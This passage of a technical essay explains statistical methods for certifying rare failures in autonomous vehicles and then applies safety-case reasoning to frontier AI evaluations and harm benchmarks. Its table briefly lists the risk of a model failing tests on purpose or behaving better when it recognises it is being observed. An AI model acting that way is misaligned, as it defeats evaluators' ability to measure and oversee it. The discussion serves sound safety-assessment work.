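The second sum is an average over the altered simulation in which each crash has weight $q(x)/p(x)$. Engineers use the same weights to correct a fixed test set after a covariate shift. In accelerated evaluation, they choose $p$ before testing, so they can make it large wherever they expect crashes.

Suppose that a team makes the other cars cut in so aggressively that 10% of the altered runs end in a crash, and that all these crashes have equal weights. For the average to be one in a million, each weight must be 1/100,000. The relative error after $N$ runs is

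$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.1\,N}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt N},$$

which is 10% when $N$ is 900. These 900 runs are as informative as 100 million plain ones.

### Failures that the altered runs miss

Now suppose the car also crashes when the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped one, and that this crash is five times as likely in use as the cut-in crash. The true crash probability is then six in a million. But the team's simulation concentrates on cut-ins and draws the second situation only once in ten million runs. After 900 runs, the team will almost certainly report a crash probability of one in a million, give or take 10%. This estimate is a sixth of the true value, and the results will contain no sign of the error.

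The method is still unbiased in the statistical sense, because its estimates are right on average. A crash of the second kind would have a weight of 50. About one team in 11,000 would encounter one, and that team's estimate would rise to 5.6%. The average estimate across all teams is six in a million, although practically every team gets one in a million.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen even with a single normally distributed variable, if failures occur at both extremes and the sampling concentrates on one of them. The estimate settles near the probability of failure at that extreme alone, while the error calculated from the runs stays small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language model outputs, calls the problem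 under-coverage.

### The cross-entropy search

The best possible sampling distribution would produce only crashes, in the proportions in which they occur on the road:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{q(x)\,f(x)}{\mu}.$$

Every weight would then equal $\mu$, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because writing it down requires knowing $\mu$. The cross-entropy method approaches it in steps:

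1. Engineers choose a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as the typical speed of the car behind, and start from ordinary traffic.
2. They simulate a batch of runs and rank them by how close each came to a crash.
3. They keep the most dangerous few per cent, and weight each by how likely it is in ordinary traffic compared with the current simulation.
4. They adjust the settings to make such runs more likely, and return to step 2.
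5. When the search ends, they draw new runs from the chosen distribution and calculate the weighted average.

The method uses near misses to guide the search before the first crash occurs. It is named after the measure of mismatch with $p^*$ that it is designed to reduce.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used this method to test two complete driving systems, one with laser sensors and the other with laser sensors and a camera. The simulated car drove along two kilometres of Californian motorway with five other cars, which were controlled by neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The search could vary about 500 quantities, including the cars' positions and speeds and part of the networks. It learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind that car 20% faster.

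This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, a modest gain compared with the 100,000-fold increase in the example. O'Kelly and colleagues had restricted the search to keep the other drivers realistic and the weights numerically stable. The simulator also ran faster than real time on many processors at once.

The comparison for the camera-based system used 50,000 altered runs and 50,000 plain ones. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous events per 100,000 runs, with standard errors. An event counts as dangerous if the time to collision falls below the limit.

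| Limit (seconds) | Cross-entropy method | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The altered runs gave the lower estimate at all four limits, which could mean that the search missed some kinds of danger. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the four rows largely count the same events and the difference is more than twice its standard error only at 0.24 seconds. For the laser-based system, O'Kelly and colleagues had 1.3 million plain runs for comparison, and the cross-entropy estimate was higher than the plain one at the strictest limit and lower at the other three.

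Subset simulation estimates the probability of rare failures without using weights. It divides the path to a crash into stages, such as ever-smaller gaps between the cars, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. For example, a crash probability of one in a million could be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. If engineers could draw independent runs at every stage, about 32,000 runs in total would give an error of 10%. Arief and colleagues warn that neither this method nor the cross-entropy search has a guarantee when nobody can analyse the system's internals.

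### Training other cars to cause crashes

A run's weight is the product of the likelihood ratios of all the quantities the simulation altered. If 250 quantities each changed the weight by 5% in the same direction, the weight would change by a factor of about 200,000, and a single run could outweigh all the others. This makes importance sampling hard to apply to long drives in heavy traffic.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, make the cars around the autonomous vehicle behave as in recordings of real traffic nearly all the time. At selected moments, one of these cars may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network. The network learns to choose probabilities that make the estimated crash rate as precise as possible. To overcome the "curse of rarity", Feng and colleagues trained it only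 on the critical moments, which meant leaving out more than 99% of the time steps in most experiments.

In the basic experiment, an automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed in 1.58 of every ten million plain runs and in 3.2 of every thousand altered ones, about 20,000 times as often. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 190 million plain runs but on average only 91,000 altered ones, about 2,100 times fewer. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 altered runs would have been enough, so unequal weights raised the number needed roughly tenfold. Other motorway experiments gave speed-ups of between 940 and 2,300 times, and a simulated German roundabout gave about 2,400.

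Feng and colleagues checked the results against 234 million plain runs. After weighting, the two simulations agreed, within their precision, on the overall crash rate, the types of crash, the speed of impact and the pattern of near misses. This agreement is much better evidence than a narrow error bar. At the reported rate, the plain runs contained about 37 crashes, which is enough to reveal a sixfold underestimate but not a missed region responsible for a tenth of all crashes. The check also required the large number of runs that the method is meant to avoid, and it would be impractical for a much safer car.

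One version of the method underestimated the crash rate because the network learned only from runs it had chosen itself. Once it stopped trying a manoeuvre, it could no longer discover the crashes the manoeuvre caused. It could even appear more precise by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training runs with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1%.

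They also drove a real car among virtual cars on two test tracks in Michigan. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas plain testing would have taken more than 20 million on each. They used a simplified model of traffic to make these trials manageable. The car received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the crash rates measured its planning and steering and would not have revealed a faulty object detector.

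### Upper bounds that allow for missed failures

Mixing ordinary runs with the altered ones can help guard against missed failures. If half the runs come from ordinary traffic, every situation is at least half as common in the simulation as on the road, so no weight can exceed two. The ordinary runs may also include failures that are absent from the altered ones. In the earlier example, about 600,000 ordinary runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one crash of the second kind.

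Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence after any finite number of runs. They tested it on a braking car and a hovering drone, both with failure rates near 1%. For the drone, whose true failure rate was about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation.

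The bound is less useful for very rare failures. Even if no run fails, it cannot fall below

$$\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,w_{\max},$$

where $1-\beta$ is the confidence and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, which is always more than one. Certifying a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 8.6 million runs, more than the three million plain runs without a failure that would support the same claim.

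Any guarantee that assumes nothing about where the failures are must also allow for a kind of failure that only ordinary runs can find, and ruling that out takes as many ordinary runs as plain simulation does. Engineers can therefore save many runs only if they know something about where failures can occur.

Arief and colleagues assume that any situation more extreme than one that causes a crash will also cause a crash. If a car crashes when another cuts in ten metres ahead, for example, it must also crash at eight metres. A classifier can then draw a boundary that is certain to enclose every failure, and the probability that a situation falls inside it is an upper bound on the failure rate. A poor classifier makes the bound too cautious, but the bound still holds. The assumption is reasonable for braking distances but much less so for an image detector, which may find a pedestrian at 30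 and 50 metres but miss the same person at 40.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The same simulator can be used for all three tasks, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

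Adaptive stress testing is designed for the second task. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning algorithm that controls disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other traffic, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and reported the near-collisions they found to the system's developers.

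Lee and colleagues look for likely failures because a search can nearly always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driving system to avoid it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly warns that making the surrounding traffic behave in extreme ways, without considering what the tested car could handle, leads to highly erroneous results.

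A test of commercial truck software shows why the collision rate in a search for failures is not the software's failure rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a car cutting in ahead of the truck and added noise to the position at which the truck perceived it. None of 2,000 plain runs ended in a collision, but 94.6% of 300 runs did when they used adaptive stress testing to search for failures.

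Warner and colleagues did not weight the altered runs back to the original noise, so neither 94.6% nor any other share of those runs estimates how often the truck would crash. The plain runs do put the crash rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence, for this manoeuvre and this noise. The noise model deliberately represented the worst noise that the sensor specification allowed.

The stress test also tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly. A second method, which trains a generative model on increasingly dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable under the noise model. Four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could react, and planner errors caused the other five. An engineer trying to repair the truck would probably learn more from those five than from hundreds of collisions that resemble one another.

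### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory estimates the rate of crashes from near misses, much as hydrologists estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. It can use recordings from real roads, so it doesn't necessarily need a simulator.

Engineers first choose a measure of danger $X$ for which a crash corresponds to a known value. One candidate is the braking needed to avoid a collision, with 10 m/s² as the physical limit. They then collect all events above a high threshold $u$, such as 4 m/s². For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

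$$\Pr(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Fitting this formula to the near misses gives the scale $s$ and the shape $\xi$. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme events are relatively common. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/s}$, and if $\xi$ is negative, $X$ has a maximum.

With $s$ equal to 1 m/s², the predicted number of crashes depends on the shape as follows:

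| Shape $\xi$ | Crashes per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 19 |

These shapes can be hard to tell apart. If the true shape is zero and engineers have 100 independent near misses, the 95% interval for the crash rate extends by a factor of more than ten in either direction. Lowering the threshold gives engineers more data, but the formula may no longer fit that data.

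The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes slightly too late. But if a car brakes well for everyone it detects and never detects people pushing bicycles, its ordinary near misses contain little information about the crashes it will cause. The extrapolation requires the traffic and the software to stay the same. Near misses that occur in clusters provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

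Simulators have to reproduce how often human drivers do something extreme. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) measured how far drivers' acceleration departed from a neural network's prediction. It fitted the departures with a heavy-tailed formula mathematically equivalent to the generalised Pareto distribution. A normal distribution underestimated the frequency of departures of more than five predicted standard deviations by a factor of over 10,000 on average. Part of this gap came from the network, because under the study's average fit typical departures were about twice as large as it predicted. A wider normal distribution would therefore have done better.

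The choice of distribution had a large effect on simulated crashes. With normally distributed departures, human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million simulated miles, although real drivers would have had about 70 at the rate that Chen and colleagues use for comparison. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so accelerating that simulation would only have produced the wrong crash rate faster. With the heavy tail, the simulated rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 2 in reality. The reported significance test implies that this simulated rate is based on only a handful of crashes, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

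### Premises that remain after the speed-up

Accelerated evaluation mainly makes it easier to satisfy the second of the original argument's six premises, that the test is large enough. It can also help with rare dangerous situations, provided they are combinations of variables already in the simulation.

The assumption that the test matches the conditions of use now applies to the weights, which depend on the traffic model. If the rate of hard cut-ins is one per 100,000 km in the model but one per 10,000 km on real roads, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be ten times too low, however many runs the team adds. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimates are most useful when the traffic model is accurate, but add that the search can still find dangerous situations efficiently when it is not. Developers looking for faults to fix can therefore tolerate a less accurate traffic model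 than assessors estimating a failure rate.

The simulator also has to be accurate enough to support the claim. An error like the 7% in Fremont and colleagues' track tests would be far too large for an estimate of one crash in a million. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which describes Dietrich and colleagues' method, recommends stating such assumptions so that others can examine and challenge them.

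Weighting also cannot account for a variable missing from the simulation. Feng and colleagues varied vehicle movements and road layouts but not the weather, which they say engineers could add with enough data. If Koopman's system with 100,000 equally common kinds of surprise is realistic, a simulation that covers 1,000 of them will underestimate the total rate by a factor of 100.

A software update can also create failures in situations that the altered runs rarely cover. Feng and colleagues found that their trained traffic worked for a second driving model without retraining, which is encouraging. But a simulation tuned to Waymo's earlier software would probably not have concentrated on cars that had already stopped for a school bus, the situation in which the 2025 fault appeared.

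## How a sound safety argument uses test results

Results from accelerated simulation, like those from a held-out test set, support a safety claim only when combined with premises that the results cannot establish. Engineers can repair the argument by stating each premise as a claim in the safety case, giving evidence for it, and recording its defeaters. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt part of the argument, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference.

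For the pedestrian detector, the repair starts with a narrower conclusion than "safe in use". The new top claim is that, on rural roads in daylight, the detector misses at most 1% of the pedestrians in the car's path, and that these misses do no more harm than the engineers assumed when they set that limit. Six claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The average miss is no more harmful than assumed | Simulated braking with realistic runs of misses | The detector never sees people pushing bicycles |
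| Luck accounts for little of the score | An interval calculated from the number of drives | Misses cluster so strongly that 40,000 images are worth 790 |
| The test matches the road | 2,000 pedestrians sampled at random on supervised drives | Labelers marked only the people whom the detector had reported |
| The road stays as it was | Logs of conditions, and new labels every few months | A new rule requires the car to brake for e-scooters |
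| The test is independent of training | Each drive is in one set only, and the team used the final set once | The training cars had driven the same streets |
| The test covers rare dangers | Staged scenarios, weighted by how often they occur | The simulator has no construction workers holding stop signs |

A reviewer can now dispute one row without rejecting the rest. Suppose she finds that the training data includes recordings from the test streets. The team records a new test set elsewhere, and recall falls from 99.5% to 98.8%. The top claim is now false, so the team has to improve the detector, restrict the cars further, or show that another sensor makes a looser limit acceptable.

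The number of defeaters that a team has answered is a poor measure of safety, because a single unanswered one could be serious. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes an older scheme that measures confidence by the share of defeaters eliminated. If engineers have eliminated three of five, their confidence is 3/5, which does not mean a 60% probability that the claim is true. One of the remaining two could be that the detector fails to recognize bicycles.

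### Requirements for the test data

AMLAS, the York method that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK, helps with the rows about data. Engineers using it write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the pedestrian detector, relevance would rule out pictures of motorways, and completeness would require pictures of people at every distance and in every kind of daylight. Accuracy concerns the labels, and balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. Engineers have to document and justify any shortfall against these requirements.

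ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, gives datasets their own life cycle, which includes requirements, verification and maintenance.

Even when a discrepancy is documented, the reader has to guess how far it lowers the score. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) reviewed AMLAS and other frameworks and found none that estimated the effect of poor data on a component's measured performance. They also doubt that developers can usually make the data good enough to ignore the problem, because practitioners told them this would cost far more than is reasonable.

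### Correcting a score with subjective logic

Burton and Herd (2024) worked through a correction for a component with a target recall of 98% and the same test result as the pedestrian detector, 39,800 passes and 200 failures. A check of 1,000 labels had found three wrong, and the data supplier had claimed, without giving evidence, that the data were 99.5% representative. The correction lowers recall from 99.5% to 98.76%, which still meets the target, but the lower confidence limit is below 98%.

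The calculation uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. The three add up to one. After $r$ observations in favour of the claim and $s$ against it,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Without any observations, an opinion consists entirely of uncertainty. To get a single probability, engineers add a fraction of the uncertainty to the belief. This fraction, called the base rate, is one half by default. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution over possible recall values, from which engineers can calculate confidence limits.

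A rule called trust discounting accounts for doubts about the data. It multiplies both $b$ and $d$ by $b'$, the belief that the data are sound, and adds the amount removed from them to the uncertainty. Herd and Burton's version of the rule reproduces the 98.76% if the supplier's 99.5% is written as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01. This is one way to write 99.5%, because half of the uncertainty counts towards the probability.

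| After taking account of | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| The label check | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% |
| The supplier's figure | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% |

The 95% interval for the last row has a lower bound of about 96.3%. The opinion in that row is only as firm as one based on about 131 observations, because doubts about the data removed almost all the weight of the 40,000 test results.

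About two thirds of the final uncertainty comes from the supplier's figure, so the team's money would be better spent on sampling pedestrians from the road than on checking another 10,000 labels.

The corrected recall is much less trustworthy than its two decimal places suggest, because it changes with the assumptions behind it. With a base rate of 0.99 instead of one half, which seems reasonable for a detector of this quality, the recall would be 99.5% again. If the team entered the supplier's figure as a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, the corrected recall would be 96.8%. If the team gave the figure no credit because nobody had supported it, the rule would return 50%, the value it gives a detector about which nothing is known.

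Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that recognises construction signs. The network found 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%, and the lower limit of the interval for a sample of that size is 95.6%. They then discounted the result for the network's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy), which reduced the lower limit to 94%. Poor calibration does not change how many signs the network found, so this reduction is more of a safety margin than a measurement. If the test data covered 90% of the listed combinations of conditions, the limit would drop to 70%. Herd and Burton accept that further studies must check how well the distributions used to calculate these limits capture the real statistical uncertainty.

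### Adding up the ways to fail

Kläs and colleagues avoid degrees of belief and add up probabilities instead. In their invented example, a car has to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability that it misses one without warning the rest of the system must be at most 0.2%. Slightly rearranged, their formula is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} \le (t+\ell)(1-o-m) + o\,(1-g).$$

Here $t$ is the test's upper limit on the miss rate, $\ell$ is the share of wrong labels, and $o$ is the probability that the car meets a situation outside its intended domain. A monitor catches a share $m$ of the misses during operation, and the car detects a share $g$ of the situations outside its domain.

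With 100,000 test images and a required confidence of 99.99%, the car must miss fewer than 149 signs if nothing else can go wrong. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. A monitor that catches some of the misses can partly offset this reduction. In the example, a monitor that catches 85 of 200 misses is credited with catching 30%, to allow for chance.

The formula pessimistically assumes that every wrong label hides a miss, and that the component always fails outside its domain unless the car detects that it has left. The result could still be too optimistic if the test set is not a representative sample of the intended domain, or if the experts' estimate of $o$ is wrong. Experts have to estimate $o$ because test data contain no information about it. Kläs and colleagues advise against giving credit for advanced out-of-distribution detection, because nobody can measure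 its success rate. They do give credit for checking the car's position by satellite, which can reliably show that the car has crossed into France.

Burton and Herd's inputs lead to a different verdict under this formula. The upper limit on the miss rate from the test is 0.57%. Three wrong labels in 1,000 are compatible with a true share of up to 0.88%. If the supplier's figure means that 0.5% of real cases are unlike anything in the test, and the component fails in all of them, the total is

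$$(0.57\% + 0.88\%) \times 0.995 + 0.5\% = 1.94\%.$$

Recall is then at least 98.06%, which just meets the 98% target that the other calculation missed. The results differ because "99.5% representative" has a different meaning in each calculation. Here it specifies exactly what share of cases the test left out, whereas in trust discounting it is a reason to doubt the whole test. The supplier did not say which it meant, and no calculus can settle that. Neither result would meet the pedestrian detector's stricter limit of 1%.

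### Checking the neighbourhood of each input

A component that classifies a test image correctly may still fail on a slightly altered copy. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include such failures in their estimate. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

$$\lambda = \sum_i q_i\,\lambda_i,$$

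where $q_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the component gets wrong. They estimate $q_i$ from how densely the recorded data fill each region, and $\lambda_i$ by running the component on random inputs from the cell.

They tried this on three artificial datasets, in which each input is a point in a square:

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Estimated failure rate in use |
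|---|---|---|
| Challenge set by Siemens | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

All three estimates are lower than the test error, which ought to worry an assessor. Dong and colleagues explain that models for such simple data are robust to small changes. Another likely reason is that most cells contain no labelled example when data are sparse. For those cells, the method takes the component's most frequent answer as the right one, so a cell where the component is always wrong counts as perfect. Dong and colleagues state that this assumes the component does better than random guessing in every cell.

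The paper lists seven assumptions. One is that the data come from the operating distribution, which the paper acknowledges is often false because developers tend to collect equal numbers of each class. All inputs in a cell must also have the same right answer and be equally likely, and the estimates for different cells must be independent. Photographs have far too many cells to check them all, so the method checks a random selection of neighbourhoods around existing images. The estimate therefore leaves out any kind of pedestrian that is missing from the data.

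The reported upper limits also seem too close to the estimates. For the Siemens data, the estimate is 0.4891% and the limit is 0.4899%, but the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.9% if the reported variance is correct.

### Safe operation as a reason for wider use

Since none of these calculations can replace experience on the road, developers can release a system in stages. The component may first run in shadow mode, where it processes real images without influencing the car. The next stages might be a few cars with safety drivers, then a few without, then more cars in more places. Developers have to justify each new stage with the record so far.

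A clean record justifies less than one might expect. Suppose that engineers begin by treating all failure rates as equally likely, which is also the default in subjective logic. After $n$ miles without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ miles is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

A company that doubles its total mileage at each stage therefore faces a 50% chance of a failure in the next stage. To keep the chance at 10%, it could add only a ninth of the miles already driven. Other evidence can justify faster growth, and conservative Bayesian inference is one way to include it. But the formula assumes that conditions stay the same, and wider use usually brings new roads and weather. The main benefit of staging is that few cars are exposed when a failure occurs.

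Each stage also produces data for the safety case. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. It builds on the safety contracts in *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024), which derive a guarantee from stated assumptions. Each new success or failure updates the guarantee for the conditions in which it occurred. If the car estimates an 80% probability that it is raining, 0.8 of the result counts toward the record for rain and 0.2 toward the record for dry weather.

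They tested the idea on a public collection of driving images, using a detector called YOLOv12. The table shows its results for people:

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The failure in fog barely changes the overall figure because fewer than one person in 1,000 appeared in fog. Twenty-two people are a small sample, but if the detector found 65% of people in such fog, the chance of its finding five or fewer of the 22 would be about one in 16,000. This calculation assumes independent outcomes, which may be wrong because several of the 22 may come from the same image. An operator could keep the cars off the road in fog at dawn and dusk until the team has collected more data.

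The records are reliable only if each result is filed under the right situation. When Herd, Kelly and Trapp deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly because there were so few real fog results to outweigh them. Their method also never reduces the weight of old results, so a long good record could hide a recent decline. If the situations are defined by many properties at once, most of the records will be nearly empty.

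*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more weight to bad results than to good ones. It attaches a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a claim in the safety case. Belief in the claim rises slowly while the indicator stays within its threshold. A violation acts as a defeater and immediately moves some of that belief to disbelief. Operators could use the updated confidence to decide when to add human supervision, retrain the component or hold back the next stage.

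This deliberately departs from Bayes' theorem, so the resulting number is better read as an alarm level than as the probability that the claim is true. The result also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a violation. In a simulated trial, the detector looked for traffic cones, and a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. A detector that missed 40% of them in every frame would never trigger the alarm, and belief in its good performance would keep rising.

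### Doubts that nobody has written down

A safety case can address only the defeaters someone has thought of. Before August 2025, a reviewer of Waymo's software might have asked whether the cars recognised school buses, but would have needed unusual foresight to ask whether a car that had stopped for one might later classify itself as an obstacle and drive on. Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge that the overall guarantee from CUBICS does not account for situations that nobody has encountered or conceived of.

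Comparing independent reviewers' findings can roughly indicate how many doubts are missing. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, one reader marked 15 fallacies in the plan to let aircraft fly closer together, the other marked 18, and they agreed on four. The second reader therefore found 27% of the first reader's fallacies. If that reader found the same share of all the fallacies, there were about 18/0.27, or 67, of which the two had found 29. Biologists estimate animal populations from the same kind of figures when they catch, mark and release animals.

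The estimate is unreliable because it is too high if the readers marked sound reasoning as faulty, and too low if some fallacies were so obvious that both readers were bound to see them. It also leaves out any doubt that neither reader had the knowledge to raise. Still, a team could ask two groups to separately list defeaters for the pedestrian detector. If their lists hardly overlap, the team has good reason to keep looking for more before it releases the car.

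## Safety claims about frontier AI models that rest on evaluations

Engineers can't list every way a pedestrian detector might fail, even though it has only one task. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, answers questions, writes programs and operates other software for almost anyone who asks. Developers test these models with evaluations, which are sets of tasks and conversations that probe for dangerous abilities or harmful conduct. They then use the results to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

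### "Cannot" and "will not"

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do if it tries, from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A model may be able to guide someone through making a biological weapon and still refuse. Evaluations can therefore support two different claims. An inability claim runs roughly as follows:

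1. Testers gave the model tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to complete, and it failed them.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. Nobody who uses the model will get more out of it than the testers did.
4. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm or help anyone else to cause it.

A propensity claim needs a different argument:

1. The model did nothing harmful in 10,000 test conversations.
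2. It behaves in use as it behaves in tests.
3. Therefore it will hardly ever do harm in use.

An inability claim gives more protection because it holds whatever users ask for and however the model responds. But developers are finding such claims harder to support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If developers cannot support an inability claim, the safety case has to rely on the model's propensities and the safeguards around it.

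Both claims need the six premises of the argument about the pedestrian detector, although each premise takes a different form. They also need two premises that the detector's engineers could ignore:

| Premise | For "the model cannot" | For "the model will not" |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures harm | The test tasks are no harder than the steps to real harm | The answers that the scorer flags are the ones that hurt people |
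| The test is large enough | Testers made enough attempts to see an occasional success | Testers ran enough prompts to see rare misconduct |
| The test matches use | Testers had the tools and skills that attackers will have | Test conversations resemble real ones |
| Use stays as it was | No later tool or retraining adds the ability | New users, tools and updates don't change the conduct |
| Test data are independent | The model has not trained to fail or refuse these tasks | The model has not trained on these prompts |
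| Rare dangers are covered | No unusual method succeeds where the usual ones failed | Conduct stays good in strange situations |
| Testers drew out full ability | Essential | Needed if greater ability opens up new kinds of harm |
| The model behaves alike when it recognises a test | It does not fail on purpose | It does not behave better under observation |

Contamination, which led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, has opposite effects on tests of dangerous skills and tests of refusal. Memorising the answers to a dangerous-skills test makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error is usually on the safe side, whereas training on the prompts of a refusal test makes a model look safer than it is.

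### What harm benchmarks measure

Deciding whether an answer about surveillance cameras is harmful takes more judgement than deciding whether a picture shows a pedestrian, on which people can usually agree. Evaluators mostly have another language model, the scorer, judge harm using written criteria. A harm benchmark therefore consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, and changing either can change the result.

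Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured these two effects separately. They took five benchmarks that all derive their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, and combined every set of prompts with every scorer. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers. The models included three from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse, and six that others had adapted, some of them for finance or medicine. For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the scorers gave these results:

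| Scorer taken from | Share of answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful details. If a safety case set a limit of 20% unsafe answers, the same answers would pass with one of the five scorers and fail with the other four.

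Across all combinations, a model's unsafe rate typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. Scorers had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

When researchers rebuild a test for image classifiers, the classifiers' rankings change much less than their scores. The rankings in this study were stable mainly at the two ends. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, but a model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the 13 places. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings also varied with the kind of harm, with an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. Some scorers penalised any explanation of how cameras or data breaches expose private information, while others penalised only usable instructions. A developer who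 claims that a model protects privacy should therefore name the benchmark. The four ordinary models in the study have only seven to nine billion parameters, so these figures don't carry over to frontier models, though the scorers would probably still disagree.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks and 79% use a pass or failure rate as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify the distinction. Most of these benchmarks therefore have the same weakness as the pedestrian detector's miss rate, which counts every miss equally.

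Yu and colleagues try to get closer to actual risk by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. In WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, self-harm came up in 5 of every 10,000 queries and hate in 14. The estimated exposure is 1.1 answers per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 6.9 for hate, about six times as many, although the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, and it leaves out how much harm each answer does.

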